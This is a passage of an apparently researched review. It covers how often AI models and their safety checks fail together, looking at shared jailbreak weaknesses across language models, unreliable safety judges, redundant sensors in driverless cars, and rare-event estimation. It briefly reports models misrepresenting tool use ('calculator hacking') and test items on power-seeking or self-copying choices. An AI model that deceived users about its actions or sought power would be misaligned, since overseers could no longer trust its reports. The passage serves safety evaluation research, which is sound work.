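These models have one billion parameters, far fewer than the models most people use. Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the main recipe with smaller models. The correlation between different runs was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at one billion. The correlation shows no clear trend with size, partly because the smaller models complied with most prompts, which leaves less variation to correlate. A large model that refuses nearly every prompt would also leave little variation, and its few failures might be more or less widely shared than those of a small model.

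The 150 models also had closely related designs and nearly identical safety training. Their average correlation with OLMo 2 1B, a model of the same size that the Allen Institute for AI pretrained separately, was only 0.636, even though its safety training was very similar. Models from different companies could be even less alike, unless the companies train against the same published jailbreaks and leave the same gaps.

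Some jailbreaks work on models of very different sizes. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that drew unsafe answers from both a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters and OPT-125m, which has 125 million. One example doesn't show how often this happens, and OPT-125m is an early model without safety training, so it would have been easy to break. The paper also examines whether shared weaknesses could be useful for defence. If prompts that break a large model usually break a small one too, a developer could try each prompt on the small model first and block it if the answer is unsafe.

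Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, looked for shared weaknesses in five commercial-scale models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and Mistral Large 3. They sorted prompts into a grid of 625 cells by two features of the wording, and searched for cells where each model gave harmful answers. To compare two models, they divided the number of cells found for both by the number found for at least one. This overlap ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. If each search had found a random quarter of the grid, the overlap would have been about 0.14.

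Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 overlapped the most, while the three Claude models overlapped with each other by only 0.48 to 0.55. Models from different companies therefore did not reliably have different weaknesses here, as with the wrong answers on benchmarks.

This is weaker evidence than the 150-model study. The searches covered less than 30% of the grid for each model, and they may have overlapped because the same search method tends to reach the same cells. Two models can also fail in the same cell without failing on any of the same prompts. Munshi and colleagues report 28 cells where all five models failed, but their counts leave 136 of the 625 cells unaccounted for.

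A longer search made 15,000 attempts on each model. It found harmful answers from Llama-3-8B in 370 of the 394 cells it reached, and none above the study's threshold from GPT-5-Mini. Judging by that search, GPT-5-Mini would have refused the prompts that drew harmful answers from Llama-3-8B, so a strong second model can help a great deal. But applying the rule of three to those 15,000 attempts does not give an upper limit on the failure rate under attack, because another attacker may search differently and find weaknesses that this search missed.

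### Judges also make more mistakes on attacked outputs

The studies above used language models to judge which answers counted as failures. A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may be less accurate on answers produced by attacks, which would make results on the two kinds of input harder to compare.

Chang and colleagues had two people check the labels given by their judge, WildGuard. Its labels matched theirs on about 84% of answers to adversarial prompts and on 91% to 94% of answers to the other kinds. Most of its mistakes on adversarial prompts were refusals that it labelled as compliance. In a check of all 150 models, the people agreed with only 53% of its compliance labels, although it missed very few answers that did comply. Correcting for this lowers average vulnerability on adversarial prompts from 53% to 28%, so the joint failure rates of 33% and 35% estimated above are probably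 much too high.

A shared judge can also make models' failures look dependent. Suppose two models refuse every prompt, but the judge mislabels both refusals as failures on the same 5% of prompts. The measured joint failure rate is then 5% and ρ is 1, even though neither model failed. To see whether this explained their results, Chang and colleagues labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. Before any correction for noise, the correlation between different runs was 0.48 with human labels and 0.57 with WildGuard's. For copies of one run, it was 0.64 with human labels and 0.77 with WildGuard's. Human labels therefore lowered both correlations, but copies of one run still correlated more than different runs did. Inconsistent human labelling would also lower the correlations, so the judge's errors may not explain the whole drop.

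Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found that four other judges, including LlamaGuard-3 and the classifier from the HarmBench test set, performed much worse. They collected human labels for 6,642 answers from four models under several kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

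People labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already called harmful, so that result leaves out the obvious refusals that any judge would get right and does not measure judges' accuracy on all attacked outputs. For Llama-3.1-8B, answers to harmful requests that no attack had modified were also among the hardest to judge, and the HarmBench classifier was right on only 45% of them.

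Using several judges does not solve the problem, because they tend to fail on the same answers. Schwinn and colleagues tested each judge on the answers that all the other judges had got wrong. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on these answers. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same. On some harmful behaviours, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. A study of joint failures under attack therefore needs human labels for at least a sample of each kind of prompt.

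## Redundant perception in automated driving and the data needed to prove it

Even without an attacker, a driverless car covers so many kilometres that it will eventually meet scenes its software misreads. A common safeguard is redundancy, in which two or more subsystems detect pedestrians and other road users. Any one of them can make the car brake, so the car misses someone only if every subsystem does. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much data a developer would need to prove that a driverless car is safer than a human driver, and whether redundancy reduces that amount.

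Gottschalk and colleagues first estimated the cost of testing the whole system directly. In Germany in 2019, there was about one road death for every 250 million kilometres driven. On their most favourable assumptions, the test would require one labelled camera image, or frame, for every ten metres, which makes 25 billion frames per death. Proof at 95% confidence requires three times as many, by the rule of three. They also assume that people will expect automated cars to be ten times safer than human drivers, and that perception errors may account for at most half of the remaining risk. Together, these two assumptions multiply the total by 20, to 1.5 trillion frames. Labelling them would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

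The researchers acknowledge that several of these factors are guesses, and their least favourable assumptions give 23,000 trillion frames. Counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the total about a hundredfold. They included frames in which nobody seems to be in danger, because some fatal accidents involving autopilots began in situations a person would have considered harmless.

### What independence would save

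On the best-case assumptions, perception is allowed to cause at most one fatal accident in 5 billion kilometres, a tolerated rate (p_tol) of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per kilometre. If two subsystems fail independently, their joint failure rate is the product of their individual rates, so each may fail at a rate of √p_tol, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is once in about 71,000 kilometres. Testing one subsystem against this target takes about 260,000 kilometres of driving. Testing both takes 52 million frames in total, almost 29,000 times fewer than the direct test.

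The 52 million figure treats each kilometre, or 100 frames, as one trial. If each frame were a trial, the figure would be about 5 million, because subsystems that failed at different points in the same kilometre would no longer count as failing together. A large company could collect either amount of data.

The saving depends on independence, and a small error correlation (ρ) removes most of it. If both subsystems fail at the same small rate *p*, the formula for the joint failure rate, *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*), simplifies to

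joint failure rate ≈ ρ*p* + *p*²

Dividing the probability that both subsystems fail by *p* gives the probability that B fails when A has failed, which is about ρ + *p*. So however reliable B is on its own, it also fails in at least a share ρ of the cases where A fails. If ρ is 0.01, each subsystem may fail at most 100 times as often as the whole system. Testing a subsystem then takes at least a hundredth of the data needed to test the whole system directly, or 15 billion frames. Using a separate test set for each subsystem, with a stricter confidence level so that both results hold at once, raises this to 37 billion.

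The next table extends the calculation to other correlations. The direct test of the whole system takes 1.5 trillion frames.

| ρ | Each subsystem may fail once in | Frames needed to test both separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71,000 km | 52 million |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 km | 74 million |
| 0.001 | 5 million km | 3.7 billion |
| 0.01 | 50 million km | 37 billion |
| 0.25 | 1.25 billion km | 920 billion |
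| 0.6 | 3 billion km | 2.2 trillion |

At a correlation of 0.6, testing the subsystems separately takes more data than testing the complete system. Adding a third subsystem helps if its failures are only weakly correlated with the joint failures of the other two. If that correlation and the one between the first two are both 0.01, the maximum saving in data rises from 100-fold to 1,000-fold. This assumption is optimistic because a scene that two subsystems both fail on is probably hard for the third.

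### Why proving independence takes as much data

A developer who wants most of the saving has to show that ρ is about as small as *p* itself, which is 0.000014 in the best case. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many paired samples this would take, meaning labelled inputs that both subsystems have processed. They used the Fisher transform, a standard formula that converts a measured correlation into a quantity with a nearly bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of about 1/√*N* for *N* samples. To show that ρ is below √p_tol, the margin of error *z*/√*N* must be no larger than √p_tol. Squaring and rearranging gives

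*N* ≈ *z*² / p_tol

For 95% confidence, *z*² is about 2.7, so the developer needs about 2.7/p_tol paired samples to prove that the subsystems are independent enough. The direct test, which this proof was supposed to make unnecessary, needs about as much data, at 3/p_tol samples.

Suppose two subsystems, A and B, each fail on one input in a thousand, and a developer wants to show that they fail together on fewer than one in a million. By the rule of three, this takes about three million paired trials without a joint failure. The developer can't use fewer trials, because only inputs where A fails can be used to test whether B catches A's failures. Three million trials contain about 3,000 failures of A, and B has to catch every one before the developer can say that it misses fewer than one in a thousand of them.

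Even independent subsystems would probably fail this test. They would fail together about three times in three million trials on average, with a 95% chance of at least one joint failure. To have a good chance of passing, they would need a joint failure rate considerably lower than the one the test is meant to demonstrate.

The count is also more reliable than the Fisher transform, which is a poor approximation for rare events with two outcomes. In this example, a single joint failure changes the estimated ρ by almost 0.0004, more than a third of the 0.001 in question, so the estimate moves in jumps and doesn't follow a bell curve. The paper's formula is also for a two-sided interval, for which *z*² would be 3.8 at 95% confidence, while the value of 2.7 is for a one-sided interval. Neither problem changes the order of magnitude.

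### The same problem in aircraft software

Two papers from 1993 had already reached this conclusion about software for aircraft and other systems where a failure can kill. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider three programs that vote once a second, each failing once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the individual rates establish only that the system's chance of failure in any hour is between zero and about 1%.

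They also show how a long test can mislead. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but suppose they actually do so once in 10 million. A 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the programs were independent, even though they fail together a thousand times more often than independent programs would.

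Measured hour by hour, the correlation ρ in this example is only about 0.01, the same value that limits the saving for a car to a factor of 100. Each program would fail about nine times in the 100 years. Even if B shared none of A's nine failures, the true share of A's failures on which B also fails could be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence.

Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence but never establish it for extremely reliable systems. Knight and Leveson could detect dependence because their student programs failed often enough for joint failures to appear during the test. Programs reliable enough for an aircraft would show no joint failures in any feasible experiment, whether or not they were independent. Butler and Finelli argue that a general formula for predicting joint failures from more easily measured quantities would not solve this, because researchers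 could check it only on less reliable programs and would then have to extrapolate. Applying a ρ measured on a benchmark to rare accidents requires the same kind of extrapolation.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for *t* hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours. An even chance of surviving a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years. They note that directly measuring the dependence between two versions of a program runs into the same problem.

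Experience with earlier projects doesn't help much either. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, someone who started with no opinion about it should give it an 11/12 probability of succeeding next time. That is far too low when a single failure could be catastrophic. Littlewood and Strigini add that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that they knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another.

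### Correlations between trained networks

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations far above 0.01 between real neural networks. They trained pairs of small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters. The training images, the architecture and the method of setting starting values could each be the same or different within a pair, which made eight combinations.

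| Dataset | Training images | ρ | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | same | 0.71 | 91% |
| EMNIST | separate | 0.57–0.58 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | same | 0.73–0.74 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | separate | 0.65–0.66 | 66% |

Changing the architecture or the starting values made almost no difference. Training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation but did not reduce joint failures. On EMNIST, the accuracies and correlations imply that both networks failed on about 6.5% of images, whether they were trained on the same images or separate ones. On CIFAR-10, the joint failure rate rose from about 22% to 26% because the networks trained on separate images were less accurate, so a developer choosing by ρ alone would have picked the pair that failed together more often.

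Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to train networks to be independent. Whenever one network gave a wrong answer, the training penalised the other for assigning probability to it. A very strong penalty brought ρ on EMNIST below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked best, lowering ρ to about 0.5 and raising the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5% by almost one percentage point.

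At least one of five networks was right on 96% of the letters after ordinary training, and on 97% after training with a moderate penalty. All five were therefore wrong on 3% to 4% of the letters, whereas five independent networks that were each wrong 9% of the time would all be wrong on about six letters in a million. Another penalty targeted the correlation directly and even made it negative, but it improved the group less. It is easy to make networks fail on different inputs if they may also fail more often, but that defeats the purpose.

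### Errors made with confidence

The correlation also depended heavily on the networks' confidence. Gottschalk and colleagues measured confidence by entropy, which is low when a network puts nearly all its probability on one answer. They added the two networks' entropies for each image and sorted the images by this sum into eight groups of equal size. In the most confident group, ρ was between 0.99 and 1 for every combination of networks. In the least confident group, ρ was about 0.25 for networks with separate training images and up to 0.45 for EMNIST networks that shared training images.

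Mislabelled images could explain the values near 1, although this is an inference that the researchers did not test. A wrong label counts as an error for both networks when both classify the image correctly. If a group contains no other errors, ρ is exactly 1. Confident errors are probably few, so someone could test this explanation by inspecting them by hand.

If the labels are right, neither network would show any doubt about the scenes that both misread, so slowing the car whenever a network is unsure would not help in those scenes.

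Most joint failures may occur among the uncertain images, even though the correlation is lowest there, because the rate of joint failure also depends on how often each network fails. If two networks each fail on half of the images in a group and ρ is 0.25, they fail together on 31% of that group. If they each fail on one image in a thousand, they fail together on only 0.1%, even when ρ is 1. Statistical tests also rejected independence among the uncertain images.

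### The case for physically different sensors

All of those networks received the same images, but developers of driverless cars can combine different kinds of sensors. A camera depends on light from the scene, a lidar measures distances with its own laser pulses, and a radar uses radio waves. Darkness or a low sun may blind a camera but makes little difference to a radar. In the Littlewood–Miller model, such sensors have different difficulty functions, whose covariance might be small or even negative.

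The design of the software determines whether a developer can use this argument in testing. If a single network receives the data from all the sensors, there is only one subsystem, and Gottschalk and colleagues say that only a direct test is sufficient. If a separate network interprets each sensor's data and the car combines the results, the developer can at least test the networks separately.

One experiment imitated different sensors by showing five networks the same three-dimensional model of a handwritten digit from different angles. The average correlation between the networks was about 0.25, compared with about 0.7 for five networks that saw identical images of letters. Individual networks were right on only 70% to 82% of the digits, but all five were wrong on only about 3%. That is still roughly thirty times the rate expected from independent networks with the same accuracies. Penalising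 shared errors brought no further benefit.

This gives some support to the case for different sensors. Varying the viewing angle helped more than anything else in the experiments, but a correlation of 0.25 would cut the data required by a factor of four at most. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their results don't apply directly to cameras, lidars and radars, which differ much more than five views of one digit do. The correlation between real sensors could be far lower, but it would have to be several orders of magnitude lower to make the proof practical.

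Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume, without such a proof, that physical faults are independent when components sit in separate housings, have their own power supplies and are shielded from each other and from the environment. They do not extend this assumption to design errors, which come from human reasoning. The assumption fits a broken camera and a broken radar well, but not two networks that both misinterpret an overturned lorry because neither had one in its training data. Heavy rain can also degrade several sensors at once. Physical differences therefore remove only some causes of joint failure, and the remaining ones are likely to involve the unusual scenes that no test covers well.

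### What driverless fleets have shown

Driving the complete car and counting accidents avoids the question of independence. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour.

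Even a fleet five times safer than human drivers would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distance needed to demonstrate the safety of imperfect cars. If the cars are really 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that they are safer, which would take the same 100 cars about 500 years. Injury rates are much easier to establish because injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths.

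Fleets have since become much larger. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published figures imply about 3 such crashes instead of 58. The count is small, but the difference is far too large to be chance, so this is strong evidence that the whole car is safer than human drivers on the streets where it operates.

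Waymo's driving record does not yet prove anything about deaths. The distance driven is close to the 275-million-mile target, but that target assumes no deaths, and Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. At Waymo's earlier pace of just over 4 million miles a week, 11 billion miles would take about half a century.

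An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, reached a similar conclusion about ordinary crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers. They had 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. No other company discloses its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate the same rates for the rest of the industry.

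All of these miles come from a restricted operational profile. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Applying this record to country roads or snow would require further evidence.

Fleet records also contain almost no information about ρ. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles could come from excellent sensors that usually fail together, or from mediocre ones that rarely do. The developer could search the cars' logs for cases where one sensor detected a pedestrian and another did not, but a pedestrian whom every sensor missed would not show up unless someone labelled the recordings or a collision followed.

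Kalra and Paddock's distances assume that nobody knows anything about a car except how far it has driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, describes the more realistic approach of estimating how much the driving adds to the developer's initial confidence. Strong claims are still hard to prove this way, and the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. If the initial confidence came from assuming that the sensors fail independently, accident-free driving does little to test that assumption.

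## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Rare-event estimation methods can estimate failures that random testing is unlikely to find. Some use more information from each test than whether the system passed. Others test mainly on inputs where failures are likely, then correct the estimate for oversampling those inputs. Researchers have recently adapted both approaches to language models, almost always to one model at a time.

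### Forecasting from near misses

Language models sample their answers at random, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one if it is repeated enough times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a single sampled answer shows a given behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. A test of 1,000 queries may produce no such answer, but some queries will have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest ones give a clue to how high the probabilities would be in a larger set.

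The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a big sample. Each elicitation probability *p* becomes a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit *a* (which is negative) and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set. The highest score to expect among *n* queries is roughly the one that a share 1/*n* of queries exceed. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives

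ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

and *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability.

The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by the same proportion. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10^−2.67 (0.2%) for 10,000 queries and 10^−1.78 (1.7%) for 100,000.

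Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They also tested whether different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) would lead a model to choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying actions in multiple-choice questions. For the dangerous substances, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers.

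The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For the dangerous substances, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they give false reassurance. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude.

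The researchers needed real queries to check their forecasts, so the forecasts extended only about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would have to extend six orders of magnitude.

The method also assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test the method when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. Even if the distribution is the same, a test can miss a small part of it. If one query in 10,000 is of a particular kind, a set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of that kind. If that kind is much more dangerous than the rest, the line fitted to the ten highest scores will give too low a forecast.

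*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives some evidence of how well past queries represent future ones. The researchers took conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared these counts with the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, using conversations with the previous model instead of with GPT-5.4 itself changed the estimates by at most a factor of about 2.5.

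The largest error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. Past conversations therefore represented ordinary use fairly well. This result covers only ChatGPT users moving between similar models, and doesn't extend to attackers or to a new kind of product.

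### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling draws more of the inputs likely to cause failures, then weights each sampled input to correct for the oversampling. The weight is the input's probability in use divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose 0.1% of inputs are of a rare kind on which a model fails 20% of the time, and it never fails on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.02%, so a test of 10,000 random inputs would find about two failures. A tester who instead draws 5,000 inputs of the rare kind and 5,000 others will find about 1,000. The rare kind makes up 50% of this test but only 0.1% of use, so each failure gets a weight of 0.1/50, or 0.002. The estimated failure rate is 1,000 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 0.02%, with a margin of error of about 6% of that value. Random testing would need about 6 million inputs to be as precise.

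The saving shrinks if the tester is wrong about where the failures are. Suppose the model also fails on one in 100,000 of the other inputs, which raises the true rate to 0.021%. There is a 95% chance that the 5,000 other inputs in the test contain no failure. If one appears, it has a weight of about 2, as much as 1,000 failures of the rare kind combined, and doubles the estimate. Importance sampling is right on average only if every input that can cause a failure has some chance of being drawn, and it is precise only if no failure has a very large weight.

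Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (five nines means 99.999%), applied this to school mathematics problems. They made about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing names and numbers, and began by choosing versions at random. Over ten rounds, they raised the probability of choosing names and numbers that kept appearing in failures. They still chose some versions the original way, so that every version could come up.

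The reduction in model runs was largest when a few inputs caused most of the failures. On one problem, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the number 35, and random testing needed 156 times as many model runs as the method did. But most reductions were less than fivefold, and there was none on a problem where the same model failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were spread across many inputs.

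The 156-fold saving was for a majority vote among 16 answers from the same model. With four answers per vote, the saving on that problem almost disappeared. A larger vote removes occasional errors, so the remaining failures are on inputs the model usually gets wrong. These failures are easier to search for, and adding more copies of the model cannot fix them.

Despite the study's title, most of the failure rates it measured were between 0.01% and 0.1%, well above the 0.001% limit for five nines. When a model never failed in a million draws, the method had no failures to work from, so Kim and colleagues could give only an ordinary upper bound of 0.00053%.

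### Changing the model to make its failures common

A failure can also be rare because a model's answers to a single prompt vary randomly and few of them fail. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, keep the prompt fixed and slightly retrain a copy of the model so that the rare event becomes common. They draw answers from the copy and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. A penalty during training keeps the copy close to the original, because a copy that produces the event in unnatural ways gives very uneven weights.

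They tested the method on events whose true probability they could calculate, such as whether a particular word appears in the 50 tokens (words or word fragments) that follow "Once upon a time". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so even an answer without the word helps to estimate how likely the word was. For GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 answers to come within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of runs, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Including the time spent training the copy, the method reduced computing time about 950-fold.

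For more common events, training the copy takes more computing time than it saves. For example, "the", "was" and "and" appear in that order in 0.26% of short answers, and estimating that rate with this method took about 59 times as much computing time as ordinary sampling.

A more serious problem for safety work is that the method can miss some of the ways the failure can happen. Training needs a signal that rewards progress towards the failure. If the failure is an agent destroying important data, the signal might reward delete commands, and the copy may then rarely destroy data by overwriting it. The penalty cannot restore a route that the signal does not reward. Yang and colleagues add that the observed weights can look stable while an important route is missing from the sample. The experiments also used models far smaller than current ones, and the method is much harder to check on realistic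 failures because nobody knows their true probabilities.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Another group of methods divides a rare event into a series of less rare ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to estimate how often a prompt makes a model produce an extremely long answer. The paper's method needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models.

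For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers began with 1,000 prompts and kept the 10% with the longest answers, all above 878 tokens. They generated variations of those prompts, again kept the 10% with the longest answers, and repeated this until many answers exceeded 20,000 tokens. After three selections, 33.5% of the answers were that long, so the estimated probability of such an answer was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 0.034%. This took 3,700 prompts, whereas random testing with the same number would have found only about one such answer.

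These rates apply to artificial prompts and don't estimate how often ordinary users would see failures. The researchers generated each 40-token prompt from random numbers with the help of a smaller model, and the choice of that smaller model changed some estimates almost sixtyfold. For one Nemotron model, changing it made overlong answers five times as likely and severe repetition one-ninth as likely. Eshra and colleagues conclude that a rare failure rate depends on both the model and the distribution of prompts. They checked their estimates against random testing only for moderately rare events.

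Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in small models by working in stages. They point out that importance sampling over inputs often finds no examples of the rarest events and so estimates their probability as exactly zero. Another method, which recombines parts of the model's internal activity as if they were independent, never estimates zero but tends to overestimate. Someone auditing a catastrophic risk might reasonably prefer overestimates. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest variant, which samples only from the original model and shifts effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in the event.

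### From one model to two

All of these methods estimate how often one model fails. A developer who uses model B to check model A needs the joint failure rate, which has two factors:

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails)

Engineers often estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of events. *A risk analysis framework for real-time control systems* (2021) estimates the probability of each event in the chain given that the earlier ones have happened. For two AI models, the probability that both fail is the probability that A fails multiplied by the probability that B fails when A does. The methods above can estimate the first, and running B on known failures of A can estimate the second. Every joint failure is also a failure of A, so a representative sample of A's failures contains about the same proportion of joint failures as the full set.

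Suppose a developer has a representative sample of 200 inputs on which model A fails, and model B also fails on 60 of them. B's failure rate when A fails is then 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 37%. If A fails on one input in 100,000, the two models fail together on about three inputs in a million. If B were as reliable as A and their errors were independent, they would fail together on one input in 10 billion.

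Two hundred failures are therefore enough to refute independence decisively, but they may be hard to collect. If A fails once in 100,000 inputs, finding 200 failures by random testing takes about 20 million inputs. Running both A and B on that many inputs would reveal 60 joint failures directly. Testing B only on A's failures avoids running B on all 20 million, but it reduces the work of running A only if the developer has a more efficient way to find failures, such as importance sampling or records of past use. Any error in A's estimated failure rate also carries over to the joint rate, so if A's rate is uncertain by a factor of ten, the joint rate is too.

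Failures found by importance sampling have unequal weights, and B's conditional rate must be calculated with those weights. Unequal weights can make a sample much less informative than its size suggests. If one of the 200 failures has as much weight as the other 199 combined, the sample is only about as informative as four equally weighted failures.

A developer can check the result by measuring how often A fails on inputs where B fails. If B fails on one input in 10,000, which is ten times A's rate, A should fail on about 3% of B's failures. A very different figure would mean at least one of the samples is unrepresentative or one of the individual failure rates is wrong.

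### When a search favours one kind of failure

Searches for failures seldom return a representative sample. Romani de Oliveira and Musiak (2018) warn in *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents in Complex Systems* that optimisation algorithms usually settle on very small regions and may miss other important ones, which can make the estimated probability wrong by many orders of magnitude. At Boeing's research division, where they work, a typical safety target is at most one accident per billion hours.

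The same problem affects the conditional failure rate. Suppose 75% of A's failures in use are arithmetic slips and 25% are misread instructions, and B shares 10% of the slips and 90% of the misreadings. The next table shows what a developer would find with three samples of 200 failures.

| Source of A's failures | Arithmetic slips | Misread instructions | B also fails | Conditional rate | After reweighting |
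|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sample | 150 | 50 | 60 | 30% | 30% |
| Search that favours slips | 190 | 10 | 28 | 14% | 30% |
| Search that finds only slips | 200 | 0 | 20 | 10% | not possible |

The search that favours slips gives a rate of 14%, with an interval of roughly 10% to 20% that excludes the true value. A larger sample from the same search would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. A developer who knows what shares of failures in use are slips and misread instructions can correct the estimate, since 0.75 × 19/190 + 0.25 × 9/10 is 30%. But the correction relies on only ten misread instructions, and nine shared failures out of ten are consistent with any rate from about 55% to almost 100%.

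Reweighting cannot correct the last row, because it multiplies what the tester observed on each kind of input, and the tester observed nothing on misread instructions. The true conditional rate is three times the estimate, but the tester cannot detect this from the 200 failures.

The direction of the error depends on the search. An attack tuned to A's particular weaknesses tends to find failures that B doesn't share, so it makes B look like a better check than it is. A list of well-known jailbreaks may make B look worse than it is if both models are vulnerable to the same published tricks. The five-nines search would have the first problem if a developer used it to test a second model. On one problem, most of the failures it found for Gemini involved the number 35, and another model's success with that number would be weak evidence of whether the two share other mistakes.

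### Direct estimates of joint rates

No published study appears to estimate how often two or more language models fail together when such failures are too rare for ordinary testing to detect. The closest work is *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, which reports how often all the models it tested answered a question wrong. Most of those rates were a few per cent, high enough for random testing to detect. On MMLU-Pro, it found only one question in 124 that all the models got wrong, too few for a precise estimate.

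Other fields estimate rare joint events. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) considers customers who lose power only when two identical supply lines both fail. Over 12 years, three of 11 failures affected both lines. Because three events are very few, the paper combines them with national statistics, in which 10% to 20% of such failures are double, and estimates 0.19 to 0.24 double failures a year. Developers of language models have no comparable industry-wide record of joint failures.

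*A Geometric Framework for the Bayesian Estimation of Joint Environmental Extremes* (2026) fits a model to observations in which at least one of two quantities is extreme, and uses it to estimate the probability of dangerous combinations. This works because environmental measurements are continuous and, unlike pass/fail results, show how close each observation came to a dangerous combination.

Elicitation probabilities are continuous, so the method of Jones and colleagues could in principle be extended to two models. If two models answer the same query separately, the probability that both answers are harmful is the product of their elicitation probabilities. A forecaster could fit the line to these products. The worst query for the pair may not be the worst for either model. A query with probabilities of 50% for A and one in a million for B gives a joint probability of one in two million,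 while a query with 1% for each gives one in 10,000. Nobody seems to have tested whether the highest products follow a straight line.

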